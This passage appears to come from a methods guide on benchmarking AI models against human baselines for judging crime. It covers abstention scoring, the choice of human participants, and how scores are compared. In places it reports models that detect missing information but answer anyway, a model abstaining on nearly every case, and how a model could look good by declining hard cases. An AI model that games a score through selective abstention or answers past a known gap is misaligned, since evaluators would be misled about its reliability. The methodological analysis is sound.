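| GPT-4, police | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini, police | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude, police | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Jain and colleagues determined which videos showed a crime by asking Mechanical Turk annotators what the person was doing, rather than whether it was a crime. The researchers then counted theft and actual or attempted break-ins as "crime" (365 videos), and waiting at the door, leaving it or talking to the resident as "no crime" (563). Two annotators labelled each video, with a third if they disagreed on anything, and the majority decided. Of the 1,500 videos annotated, the researchers kept those that met all their criteria, including agreement about the activity. Requiring agreement tends to remove the videos for which "cannot tell" would have been the best answer.

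The questions about theft and break-ins also did not allow "unsure" as an answer, although the questions about gender and skin tone did. An annotator who saw a woman pick up a parcel had to decide whether she was stealing it, even though the footage could look the same if the resident had asked her to collect it. Trying to open the house door counted as an attempted break-in, even if the person was a guest at the wrong address.

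Jain and colleagues mainly analysed the police question. They excluded refusals, which give no information about the video, and kept ambiguous replies. Both choices are defensible, but they have a large effect on the results. GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 20% of the remaining replies, but only 4% of all its replies. On videos without an annotated crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of replies (again excluding refusals), Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%.

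The study's published counts can be used to score the crime question as a benchmark would, although the study doesn't do this itself. The last row is for a judge who always answers "no".

| Judge | Share answered | Accuracy on answered | Correct out of all replies | Mean score at *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 66% | 47% | −0.27 |
| Gemini | 10% | 51% | 5% | −0.09 |
| Claude | 70% | 63% | 44% | −0.33 |
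| Always "no" | 100% | 61% | 61% | −0.57 |

Gemini is by far the worst of these judges if every ambiguous reply counts as an error and the best under the penalty, although its replies are the same in both columns. All four judges score below zero under the penalty, so a judge that never answered would have beaten them. This isn't a fair test of the models' willingness to abstain, because nobody had told them about a penalty or offered them the option.

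Refusals also skew GPT-4's figures. It refused the crime question in 36% of replies about videos with an annotated crime and in 23% of the others, so a smaller share of the remaining replies concern videos with an annotated crime. Always answering "no" on that subset would score 65%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66%.

### Were the ambiguous replies errors?

For many of the theft videos, "cannot tell" was arguably the right answer to the crime question, because ten silent frames seldom show who owns a parcel. If so, a model that declined to call the person a thief gave a more careful answer than the reference.

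However, Gemini doesn't appear to have been checking for missing facts. Its replies were ambiguous 88% of the time for thefts and 98% of the time for people talking to the resident, where there was less reason to suspect anything. A judge who abstains in nearly every case gives no information about any particular one, even if some of the abstentions are correct.

The ambiguous category also mixed different kinds of reply. The researchers counted a reply as a "yes" only if it began with that word, so a hedged recommendation could be classed as ambiguous. In one of their examples, Claude's reply to the police question was that the images don't settle the matter but that it would be reasonable to notify the authorities. In another, about a vehicle break-in, Gemini's reply was that it depends on whether the person is acting suspiciously, which the frames were supposed to help determine.

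Jain and colleagues call it *norm inconsistency* when a model recommends calling the police after denying that there is a crime or giving an ambiguous reply. That seems too strict for some of the ambiguous replies, because people can sensibly report something they aren't sure is a crime. Claude also recommended calling the police in 424 of 912 replies about people who came to the door and waited, which is much harder to defend.

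### Models that mention a gap and answer anyway

Reasoning models can notice that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two open reasoning models questions in mathematics, history, science and medicine that lacked a necessary premise. The models mentioned the gap in their written reasoning for 45% and 53% of the questions but abstained on only 19% and 21%. In most cases where they had identified the gap, they answered anyway. No model in the study's comparison, open or closed, abstained on more than 41.4% of such questions.

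Telling the two models to first check for missing information raised abstention to 53% and 66%. Training them to say whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it raised abstention to 88.5% and 72.4%. For a wrongdoing benchmark, this suggests asking both models and people "Is any fact you need missing?" before asking for the verdict. A yes-or-no verdict alone can't show whether a judge overlooked the missing consent or noticed it was missing and guessed.

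Instructions to abstain are much less effective when the text contains a false statement. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked three small models factual questions about retrieved passages and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. When the passages didn't contain the answer, the models almost never gave one. When Setiawan edited a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

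Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, even a correct one. This is harsh because no other passage contradicted the false one, and the models could answer only 12% of these questions from memory. But the result matters for case descriptions that include testimony. If a suspect says that his neighbour let him take the bicycle, the description appears to contain the missing fact, and a judge may stop looking for it. A benchmark builder should either guarantee that everything in the description is true or include evidence that gives judges a reason to doubt the suspect.

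### Asking judges to name the missing fact

A "cannot tell" answer alone doesn't show whether the judge found a real gap in the information. Scoring the judge's reasoning could show this. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict, using 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3.

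The instructions to the experts say that a good response makes no unwarranted assumptions about background conditions, people's motives or their culture. It should state any assumptions it needs, and it may work out what follows from different ones. It should also identify important *defeaters*, conditions that would change the reasoning. For the bicycle, such a response would be "If she agreed, this isn't theft. If she didn't, and he knew that and meant to keep it, it probably is."

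The models met between 32% and 69% of the criteria in the category that includes these items. The category also covers spotting the relevant moral considerations, so the figures don't show how often models made unwarranted assumptions.

Experts who write criteria can make assumptions of their own. In one scenario, a climber called Alex shows signs of altitude sickness on a Himalayan expedition. The text describes Alex as the "most reliable" climber, but one criterion awards two points for identifying Alex as the strongest. A careful reader could lose those points by sticking to the text.

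A wrongdoing benchmark can use a shorter version of this method, in which anyone who answers "cannot tell" names one missing fact and says how it would change the verdict. Raters then check the reply against the list of facts that the legal or moral standard requires. They would accept "I would need to know whether she had agreed" but reject "I would need more context", because it doesn't name a specific fact.

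### Can a model avoid hard cases by abstaining?

If an evaluator publishes only the accuracy on answered cases, a model can look good by declining the difficult ones. Methods that increase abstention also lead models to abstain on answerable questions. After the training by Gu and colleagues, the two models gave no substantive answer to 7.6% and 5.3% of the complete questions, all of which they had answered before. One of Setiawan's methods, which abstains when the passage conflicts with the model's memory, cut answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also abstained on half of the questions that the models could answer correctly from good evidence.

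But a model should abstain when the description lacks necessary facts, not when the case is merely hard. A theft charge may depend on a difficult point about dishonesty even though the description states every relevant fact. A good lawyer can decide that case, so abstaining on it is a shortcoming, whereas no lawyer can decide the bare bicycle sentence. Because both abstentions score 0, the evaluator should report abstention rates separately for descriptions that passed the tests for missing facts and for those that failed. A model that abstains on 5% of the sufficient cases and 90% of the insufficient ones is using the option well, while one that abstains on half of each is not, however accurate its other answers are.

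Evaluators can also require a judge that answers "cannot tell" to say which verdict is more likely. This second answer counts only toward a separate forced-choice accuracy score that covers every case, so neither people nor models can raise that score by abstaining. Evaluators can then see whether the judge would have been wrong on the cases it declined.

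## Choosing and instructing the human participants

Researchers who want to claim that a model judges theft "better than people" should decide which people they mean before they recruit anyone.

A dispute about GPT-4's score on the American bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, shows how much the comparison group matters. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it put the model's score at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), objected that this estimate relied on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that the same score was below the 69th percentile of July candidates, near the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, and near the 48th percentile of those who passed. The last figure is the relevant one for comparing GPT-4 with newly qualified lawyers.

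### What lay people know about the law

Lay people are cheap to recruit, but they may not know the law well enough to judge whether an act is a crime without seeing the statute. In *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001) tested how well Americans know their own state's criminal law. They chose four states that each had an unusual law and recruited 203 employees of the state universities there. Participants read four short stories and chose what punishment, if any, to give in each. They then went through the stories again and said what punishment they thought their state's law would give.

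| Conduct | Where it was a crime | Residents there who expected punishment | Residents of the other states who expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past an unconscious mugging victim without calling for help | Wisconsin | 36% | 39% |
| Killing an attacker when one could safely have driven away | North Dakota, Wisconsin | 79% | 71% |
| Not reporting the whereabouts of a friend who committed a felony | South Dakota | 80% | 76% |
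| Shooting a fleeing burglar to recover property | All except Texas | 77% | 49% |

When asked about the duty to report a felon, 80% of the South Dakotans and 76% of the people in the other three states gave the same answer, which was correct only in South Dakota. A human baseline of 80% from South Dakota would have measured a common assumption that happened to match the local statute, rather than knowledge of the law.

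People seem to have inferred the law from their own opinions. In all four stories, the punishment a participant favoured predicted the punishment they thought their state's law imposed. The actual law predicted it only for the shooting of the burglar, and Darley and colleagues suspect that Texan attitudes produced the Texan law rather than the reverse. Everybody gave their own opinion first, so some may have repeated it when asked about the law, but that can't easily explain why residents of states with opposite laws gave nearly the same answers.

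Living in a state for a long time made no difference, and education helped little. In North Dakota and Wisconsin, the more educated participants expected lighter sentences for killing the attacker, although those were the states that punished it.

Darley and colleagues deliberately avoided crimes such as murder that everyone recognizes, so the study doesn't measure legal knowledge in general. Lay people would presumably do better on an ordinary theft. But they are likely to do badly wherever the law departs from what seems right to them, and a benchmark needs such cases to distinguish legal from moral judgement. Researchers who want a legal baseline from lay people should show them the rule. Without it, the answers are mostly moral opinions, and researchers should describe them that way.

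### Telling mental states apart

Giving participants the text of the rule may not be enough when the verdict depends on the accused's state of mind. The Model Penal Code ranks four guilty states of mind. A person acts *purposefully* if he wants to cause the harm, *knowingly* if he is practically certain that he will cause it, and *recklessly* if he sees a substantial risk and ignores it. He acts *negligently* if he fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

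In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can distinguish four guilty states of mind. They wrote 30 stories about a man called John, each in five versions, one for each guilty state and one in which he is blameless. In one story, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Participants read what John wanted, knew or overlooked, so they only had to match this to a definition. In this experiment, 201 adults classified 30 stories each, with the definitions in front of them.

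| John's state of mind | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

The average is about 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Nine professors of criminal law classified the same stories before the experiments and were right 84% of the time.

Legal training probably explains much of this difference, but the two groups didn't do quite the same task. Each professor read all five versions of every story and could notice how they differed, while each lay participant read only one version. Shen and colleagues had recruited the professors to check the wording and didn't intend their scores as a baseline. Without one outlier, who must have scored about 40% or less, the professors' average rises above 90%. A criminal law professor with a score that low is more likely to have misunderstood the task than the law,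 and with only nine experts, that score lowers the average by at least six points.

Shen and colleagues asked other participants how severely John should be punished. Under the Code, a knowing harm is worse than a reckless one, but participants mostly punished the two alike. They still did so when they read the definitions beforehand, had them on the screen or practised the classification first. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a page of instructions to make lay people apply this distinction as the law intends.

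How much this affects a baseline depends on the offence. If an offence requires only recklessness, someone who mistakes a knowing act for a reckless one still gives the correct verdict, because the Code treats a more serious state of mind as sufficient. But if the offence requires knowledge, someone who makes the same mistake will acquit a guilty person. Lay people could therefore score almost as well as lawyers on one offence and much worse on another, so researchers should report human results for each offence separately.

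### Judges and juries

Judges know the law better than jurors, but a judge who disagrees with a jury isn't necessarily right. Kalven and Zeisel's classic study of American trials from the 1950s compared juries' verdicts with those the judges would have reached in the same cases. According to the encyclopedia article *Jury*, Heuer and Penrod later repeated the comparison and found agreement in 74% of criminal trials. In 23%, the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, leaving about 3% in which the jury convicted a defendant whom the judge would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), found essentially the same rate of agreement as Kalven and Zeisel, and also found that judges convicted more often than juries when the evidence was of middling strength.

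Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34% of the disagreements to different conclusions about the facts alone, 21% to values alone, and 45% to both. For example, a jury might accept a broader right of self-defence than the law allows. As *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) summarizes their explanation, jurors feel free to bring in values from outside the law when the evidence is close. So two people who sat through the same trial can reach different verdicts even if neither is missing any facts.

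Judges and juries agreed in 74% of Heuer and Penrod's trials, and in nearly nine in ten of the disagreements the judge favoured conviction. The judges would therefore score 74% on a benchmark that used the jury verdicts as reference answers. The juries would get the same score, and look too lenient, if it used the judges' decisions instead. Neither score would show that anyone had judged badly. A benchmark of jury verdicts needs participants who could sit on a jury, though even they would differ from a real jury, which discusses the case before it votes.

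### Lie detection and professional experience

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, and found that people distinguish lies from truths with 54% accuracy. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear.

Because of this tendency, the score depends on the proportion of lies in the set. If the two rates stayed the same, people would score about 60% on a set with 10% lies (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.61) and about 48% on a set with 90%. A human score below 50% on a set made up mostly of lies therefore wouldn't show that those participants were unusually poor judges. The rates might also change, since people might grow suspicious after hearing many lies.

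The 54% also comes from judges who had brief, real-time exposure to strangers and no special aids. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that trained judges or told them what to look for. Accuracy averaged 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for both together. In experiments that varied whether judges had seen the speaker before, accuracy was 56% for those who had and 52% for those who had not. A participant who hears eight statements from the same suspect therefore has a small advantage over a model that receives each statement in a new conversation.

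*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that people who assess credibility professionally, such as police officers, are no more accurate than others, and that individuals barely differ in this ability. This result concerns judgements of recorded statements, and detectives may be more skilled at finding evidence and asking questions. Experienced detectives would probably score close to chance on a benchmark of recorded statements, so the claim that a model "outperforms experienced detectives" is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers should choose experts who have shown skill at the benchmark's task by passing a qualifying test with separate cases, and describe the population as people who passed that test.

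### Uneven results from qualified lawyers

Even among qualified lawyers, the human score can depend heavily on who takes part. For *LegalBench.PT*, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn university exam papers into 4,723 questions on Portuguese law, most of them multiple-choice or true-or-false. They recruited 22 lawyers, nearly all of whom answered one batch of 50 questions covering ten areas of law. For seven batches, two lawyers answered the same questions.

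The lawyers' scores ranged from 56.1% to 91.4%, with an average of about 72%. GPT-4o averaged about 85% on the same batches. On one batch, one lawyer scored 65.8%, another 91.4% and GPT-4o 88.1%. If only one of them had taken part, the model would have looked either far better or slightly worse than a lawyer, depending on which one it was. Luck can shift a score on 50 questions by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 25 points by itself. Specialization may account for some of the difference, because a family lawyer may not have studied public international law since university.

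Canaverde and colleagues then questioned two of the lower-scoring lawyers, who had answered 32 of their 100 questions incorrectly. The lawyers commented on 13 of these. In six cases, the question was ambiguous and their answer was also defensible. In the other seven, they had made a careless mistake, and they said they had overlooked details because they were answering so many questions in a row. If the same proportions held for all 32 errors, about 15 would come from ambiguous questions, and accepting those answers would raise the lawyers' score from 68 to about 83 out of 100. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 13 answers, and the same correction might also raise the models' scores.

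In Canaverde and colleagues' study, the lawyers mostly scored closer to the weaker models than to the strongest. Some of the gap, however, reflects flawed questions and tiredness, which have little to do with how well Portuguese lawyers know the law.

### Matching the participants to the claim

The table gives a suitable group for some common claims, along with a convenient group that would mislead.

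| Claim about the model | People to recruit | Convenient group that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It applies the English law of theft as well as a specialist | Criminal lawyers who practise in England and Wales | Lawyers from other fields or countries |
| It predicts jury verdicts as well as ordinary people do | Adults eligible for jury service there | Students |
| It could replace a platform's moderators | Working moderators, with their usual guidelines and time limits | Volunteers seeing the rules for the first time |
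| It judges everyday morality as a named society does | A sample of that society, with quotas for age and education | Whoever signs up first on a website |

Students are a poor substitute for jurors. Shen and colleagues cite a survey of three counties in Washington State in which only 1% of jurors gave their occupation as student. They instead recruited citizens aged 18 to 65 from 47 states through a survey company and screened out people with felony convictions to approximate a jury pool. But only 1% of their participants had not finished high school, compared with 18% in the census figures they used. Education may well affect how carefully people read a legal definition, so online participants could give too favourable a picture of the public.

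People also choose whether to take part. Darley and colleagues emailed 700 university employees, of whom 29% took part, 25% refused and the rest never replied. Those who volunteer for a study about crime may be more interested in the law than those who don't. Researchers can't remove this bias entirely, but they can publish the response rate and compare participants with the population on age, education and occupation.

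Recruiting both lay people and specialists often makes sense. Suppose lay people score 65% on a set of theft cases, specialist lawyers 92% and a model 80%. The model then applies the statute better than the public but worse than specialists. Researchers who recruited only one group could report that the model is better or worse than people, depending on which group they chose.

### The same task and materials

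*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. It offers a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, and a checklist for planning one. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also asks for human baselines that are validated and statistically robust. It covers the use of existing automated tests, so it doesn't explain how to build a baseline.

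Researchers designing a human baseline should start with a single set of instructions for people and models. For a theft benchmark, it might read: "These events took place in England. Decide whether the man committed theft, using the definition printed here. Do not assume facts that the description leaves out. Answer yes, no or cannot tell. A correct verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and 'cannot tell' scores zero."

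A few people from the intended population should try the instructions first and explain aloud how they understand them. If they take "cannot tell" to mean "I am not completely certain", the wording needs to change in both the instructions and the model's prompt. Canaverde and colleagues sensibly simplified the models' prompts slightly for the lawyers. Rerunning the models on the simplified wording would cost very little and would show whether the change affected their scores.

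Equal materials are harder to define because a large model has probably read the Theft Act 1968 during training, while most lay people never have. Giving both the relevant sections makes the task mainly a test of applying the law. If researchers want to test knowledge of the law, they should leave the statute out for both and decide whether people may look it up. Canaverde and colleagues let the lawyers consult legal texts, books and the internet but not colleagues or language models. This is closer to ordinary legal work than a closed-book exam is, so it suits a claim about lawyers in practice much better than one about what lawyers remember.

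Practice cases count as materials too. Shen and colleagues gave every participant five practice stories, one for each state of mind and all separate from the experiment's own stories, so that participants could get used to the screen and the task before their answers counted. If researchers also tell participants whether their practice answers were right, the model's prompt should include the same cases and answers. Participants also infer a base rate from the practice cases, so people who see four thefts among five examples will expect mostly thefts afterwards. The mixture should match the test set, or researchers should tell participants that it doesn't.

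The order of the cases can also affect people's judgements. Each participant should get the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. If accuracy drops between the first third of a session and the last, the session is probably too long. A model that receives every case in a new conversation can't tire or learn from earlier cases, so the results should also mention any rise in human accuracy over a session.

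### Time and pay

A person reading about 240 words a minute needs 18 seconds to read one of Shen and colleagues' 73-word stories, plus time to think about the answer. Researchers can use such estimates to plan a session and to spot people who can't have read the text. They should record the time spent on every case and publish the median. A strict time limit makes sense if the claim is about moderators who have to decide quickly. Otherwise, it also tests participants' reading speed, which isn't tested in the model.

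Low pay may encourage rushing. Shen and colleagues spent about $7 on each participant for a session of 30 stories, or 23 cents per story. A flat fee per case rewards people for finishing quickly, so researchers should pay for the time a careful reader needs, which they can measure in the trial run.

A bonus for accuracy should follow the scoring rule. Suppose there are 40 cases and a wrong verdict loses three times as much as a correct one earns. Participants could start with a bonus of $6, gain 5 cents for each correct verdict and lose 15 cents for each wrong one, so the final bonus would be between $0 and $8. If the bonus rewarded correct verdicts but didn't penalize wrong ones, participants would have a reason to guess, while the model's instructions discouraged it.

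Even under the better scheme, somebody who clicks "cannot tell" 40 times without reading keeps the full $6. Researchers should therefore include some cases with answers so obvious that no attentive reader would abstain, and tell participants that abstaining on several of them forfeits the bonus.

### Attention checks and exclusions

Canaverde and colleagues suggest that future studies add control questions to detect recurring distraction. For a case description, a good control question is about a fact that the text states plainly, such as whether the neighbour had agreed to lend the bicycle. It shouldn't require legal judgement, because excluding people for misunderstanding dishonesty would remove errors that the baseline is supposed to measure.

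Excluding people because of their scores is worse, because it inflates the average. Suppose every participant answers 20 yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin, without reading them. The average score is 50%. If the researchers then drop everyone who scored below 50%, on the theory that they weren't trying, the remaining participants average about 57%, which is higher than the average for human lie detection.

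To avoid this, researchers should write down their exclusion rules before they see any answers, ideally in a dated public registration. A reasonable set would exclude people who are outside the stated population, fail two of three control questions, or answer more than a quarter of the cases faster than a person could read them. Darley and colleagues excluded six people who had lived in their state for less than a year, a rule that follows directly from asking whether people know their state's law. The rules should also cover people who stop early. One of the Portuguese lawyers answered only 33 of 50 questions, and Canaverde and colleagues kept those answers. That is defensible, but if researchers make such a choice after seeing the score, readers can't tell whether the score influenced them.

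Excluding inattentive participants can make people look better than they are at work, since real moderators and jurors also lose concentration. This matters if the claim is about replacing those people, although someone who clicks through a survey for a few dollars may be less careless in a job where mistakes have consequences. A claim about what people can do with full attention needs attentive participants. Researchers can publish the score with and without the exclusions, and state beforehand which one they will compare with the model.

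### Participants who use AI

Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2010, when participants couldn't ask a chatbot for the answer. Today, a participant working online can paste a case description into a language model and copy its verdict.

The effect on the baseline is easy to calculate. Let *H* be the score of people working alone, *M* the score of the model they copy from, and *a* the share of answers they copy. If they copy equally often on easy and hard cases, the measured human score is

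(1 − *a*)*H* + *aM*.

If people score 70% alone and copy 30% of their answers from a model that scores 90%, the measured human baseline is 76%. If that model is also the one under test, the gap between people and the model shrinks from 20 points to 14. In general, copying a fraction *a* of answers shrinks the gap to (1 − *a*) times its true size, whichever of the two is better. Copying also makes their errors look more alike, and a reader might take that as evidence that the model reasons as people do.

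The instructions need to ban AI use, but the ban is hard to enforce because researchers can't see what participants have open in another window. Disabling copy and paste slows people down, though they can still photograph the screen. Researchers can ask about AI use at the end and promise that the answer won't affect anyone's pay. Some participants will admit to it, and the number who do is a lower limit on how many used AI.

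The most convincing check for AI use is to have a randomly chosen part of the sample do the task in a supervised room or on a computer without internet access. If the supervised participants score 70% and the unsupervised ones 76%, AI use is a likely cause, though supervision may also change how hard people try. Researchers can also look at cases where popular models make the same unusual mistake. If unsupervised participants make that mistake much more often than supervised ones, some of them are probably copying from a model. One such answer doesn't show that a particular participant copied, since people can make the same mistake unaided.

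For some claims, participants should use AI. For example, a platform that already gives its moderators an AI assistant would want to know how a model working alone compares with moderators who use one. Researchers should give a separate group a named model and instructions for using it. That group's score is a baseline for assisted people, and researchers shouldn't average it with the score of people who worked without AI.

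### What to publish about the participants

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what resources they had during the test. If researchers compare different statistics for humans and the model, such as a median with a mean, they should justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. These rules are not specific to chemical or biological risk.

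Developers don't always meet this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences.

A wrongdoing benchmark should also publish the complete instructions, the practice cases, the median time per case, the pay and bonus rules, and the number of people excluded under each exclusion rule. It should release each participant's answers without names, if consent and privacy law allow. Readers could then check whether a few people caused a low average, as the outlier did among the nine law professors, or recalculate the baseline for participants who resemble the population they care about.

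## Scoring people and models on the same terms

Even when people and a model have judged the same cases, researchers can combine the answers in ways that favour one side. Suppose a large group judges ten theft cases. In eight of them, 80% of participants give the correct verdict. In the other two, only 30% do, perhaps because most people don't know that taking a bicycle for one night isn't theft.

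The *average score* is the mean of the participants' individual scores. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70%. The *majority-vote score* is the percentage of cases in which the group's most common answer is right. Here that answer is right in the eight easier cases and wrong in the two harder ones, so the score is 80%. The *best individual score* is the highest score any participant achieved, which could well be 90% or 100%.

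A model that gets the same eight cases right beats the average person by ten points, ties with the majority, and may lose to the best participant. Whether the model outperforms humans therefore depends on which human score the researchers chose.

### Which human score suits which claim

The average score suits claims about a typical member of the group working alone, such as a moderator who reviews posts independently. If the claim is that a model could replace a panel, the majority vote is the fairer comparison. The panel's size affects its score. In the ten-case example, a majority vote of three people chosen at random for each case would score 76% on average, and a vote of five would score 79%.

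Majority voting helps only where most people are right. In the two harder cases, one person has a 30% chance of being correct, but a panel of five has only a 16% chance. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in real annotators. Crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals, except for the kinds of error that individuals made more than half the time.

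The best individual score is mainly useful for showing that a person can do the task at all, and luck inflates that score. If 20 equally able people judge the ten cases, there is a 91% chance that at least one scores 90% or more, even though each has an expected score of 70%. Researchers who want to know how good the best people are should select them using half of the cases and report their scores on the other half.

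Benchmarks have mixed individual and majority-vote scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best systems outscored people on six. For one task, about word meanings, the human score was 80%, the average of four annotators who scored between 79% and 82%. For most of the others, it was a majority vote. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the majority vote of five people was right 93.6% of the time. A ranking based on all ten tasks therefore compares the systems with typical individuals on one task and with panels on others.

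People also judged far fewer cases than the systems did. On six of the tasks they answered only 100 questions, which for one task was 3% of the test set. If people can't judge every case, researchers should give them a random sample and compute the model's score on the same sample. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends using the same trials for people and algorithms wherever possible, and otherwise matching the trials on their main features.

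### Several runs of one model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same case. Researchers often run a model several times and can then report the average score across runs, the score of the majority vote, or the score of the best run. They should compare each of these with the corresponding human score.

Suppose a model behaves exactly like a random participant, with an 80% chance of being right on each of the eight easier cases and a 30% chance on each of the other two. It scores 70% on average, but the best of 20 runs will probably score at least 90%. Comparing that run with the average person would show the model ahead by 20 points or more, even though it is no better than a person.

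A less obvious mismatch comes from *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model that answers in one word always gives its most likely answer, which is the one that would win a vote over many ordinary runs. The model in the example would then score 80% in a single run. Comparing that score with the average person's favours the model, because only the model's score reflects the benefit of a vote.

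Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce random variation, partly because doing so can change the score. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature raises a model's expected accuracy on true-or-false questions from 67% to 75%. Temperature zero is the right setting for the test if users will run the model that way, but evaluators should consider its effect on the model's score when choosing a human score for comparison.

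### One label or five

The format of a question can change a score more than the judge's ability does. Suppose a benchmark has five labels: theft, fraud, assault, threats and criminal damage. One version asks only whether the case involves theft. Another asks for every label that applies and accepts only an *exact match*, with all five decisions correct. Each label can be present or absent, so this second version has 2⁵ = 32 possible answers.

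A judge who tosses a coin for every label scores 50% on a single yes-or-no question and about 3% when all five labels must match. A judge who is right about each label 80% of the time, independently of the others, scores 80% on the first task and 0.8⁵, or 33%, on the second. If people did the first task and a model did the second, people could score 80% and the model 33% even though both were equally accurate on each label.

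Nobody can correct for this afterwards from the two totals alone. A judge with 80% accuracy on every label gets an exact-match score of 80% if the errors all fall in the same cases, and zero if they are spread as widely as possible. The 3% chance level can also mislead, because a judge who always answers "none" gets an exact-match score of 60% when 60% of the cases involve no wrongdoing.

Jeong and Lee tested AI systems on South Korean criminal cases and scored the same answers in two ways. One system had a macro-F1 of 0.76 for guilty or not guilty, but 0.47 for its reasoning through three legal stages, where it also had to locate the ground for an acquittal. These are not exact-match scores, but they show how much more detailed scoring can lower the result for one system on one set of cases.

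Researchers should ask people and models the same question. If both choose from the five labels, researchers should publish the exact-match score and the accuracy on each label. They shouldn't derive a yes-or-no verdict from people's answers about the separate parts of a rule, since people asked about the parts tend to find more violations than people asked about the whole rule.

### Base rates and two kinds of error

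Where acquittals are rare, high accuracy may only mean that a judge always says "guilty", so researchers need two further figures. The *false-guilty rate* is the share of innocent defendants whom the judge calls guilty, and the *false-not-guilty rate* is the share of guilty defendants whom the judge calls not guilty. If *b* is the base rate, *G* the false-guilty rate and *N* the false-not-guilty rate, then

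accuracy = *b*(1 − *N*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *G*).

Both error rates are necessary because a judge can make either one zero by giving the same answer every time. If judges may abstain, the evaluation also needs separate rates of "cannot tell" answers for innocent and guilty defendants.

Base rates can also distort a comparison between people and software. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again within two years. In one set of defendants, only 11% were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reached 89% accuracy on this set, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested, so its score is no evidence that it could tell the defendants apart. People overestimated the risk and scored 60%, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the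 base rate. Other participants, who learned after each prediction whether it was right, scored 83% on their last ten.

Accuracy can also hide the value of extra information. In two other sets, Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. The accuracy of their statistical model barely changed, because "no" remained the best answer for almost everybody. But the model got better at ranking defendants by risk, while people hardly improved. Researchers who compare a restricted view with a full view on a lopsided set could therefore wrongly conclude that the hidden facts don't matter. They can check the ranking if they ask for a probability as well as a verdict.

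### The Korean acquittals

Jeong and Lee's study shows how different the two error rates can be. It uses 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions, so Jeong and Lee could measure errors in both directions.

Earlier researchers had little material of this kind, so they made synthetic innocent cases by having a program rewrite real cases to remove the guilt. The results can be odd. In one from a Chinese dataset, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building, then locks the door and leaves because he thinks she has fallen asleep. In one of the real Korean acquittals, the driver's innocence is not obvious from the description, in which a passenger punches him, he grapples with the passenger, both fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury.

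Jeong and Lee tested LJPIV, an earlier method that trains a small open model on synthetic innocent cases, along with untrained versions of the same model. They also built OBJECTION, in which the model reaches a judgement, argues against it as a defence lawyer, then decides again. It does this separately for whether the act fits the offence, whether something justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. In a rival method, several copies of the model debate the case. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates using the formula above.

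| Judge | False-guilty rate | False-not-guilty rate | Accuracy on the Korean set | Accuracy if 99% were guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJPIV | 82.9% | 50.1% | 29.5% | 49.6% |
| Untrained model, reasoning in stages | 84.5% | 10.0% | 43.7% | 89.3% |
| Debate | 43.0% | 5.3% | 71.3% | 94.3% |
| OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Always "guilty" | 100% | 0% | 37.8% | 99.0% |

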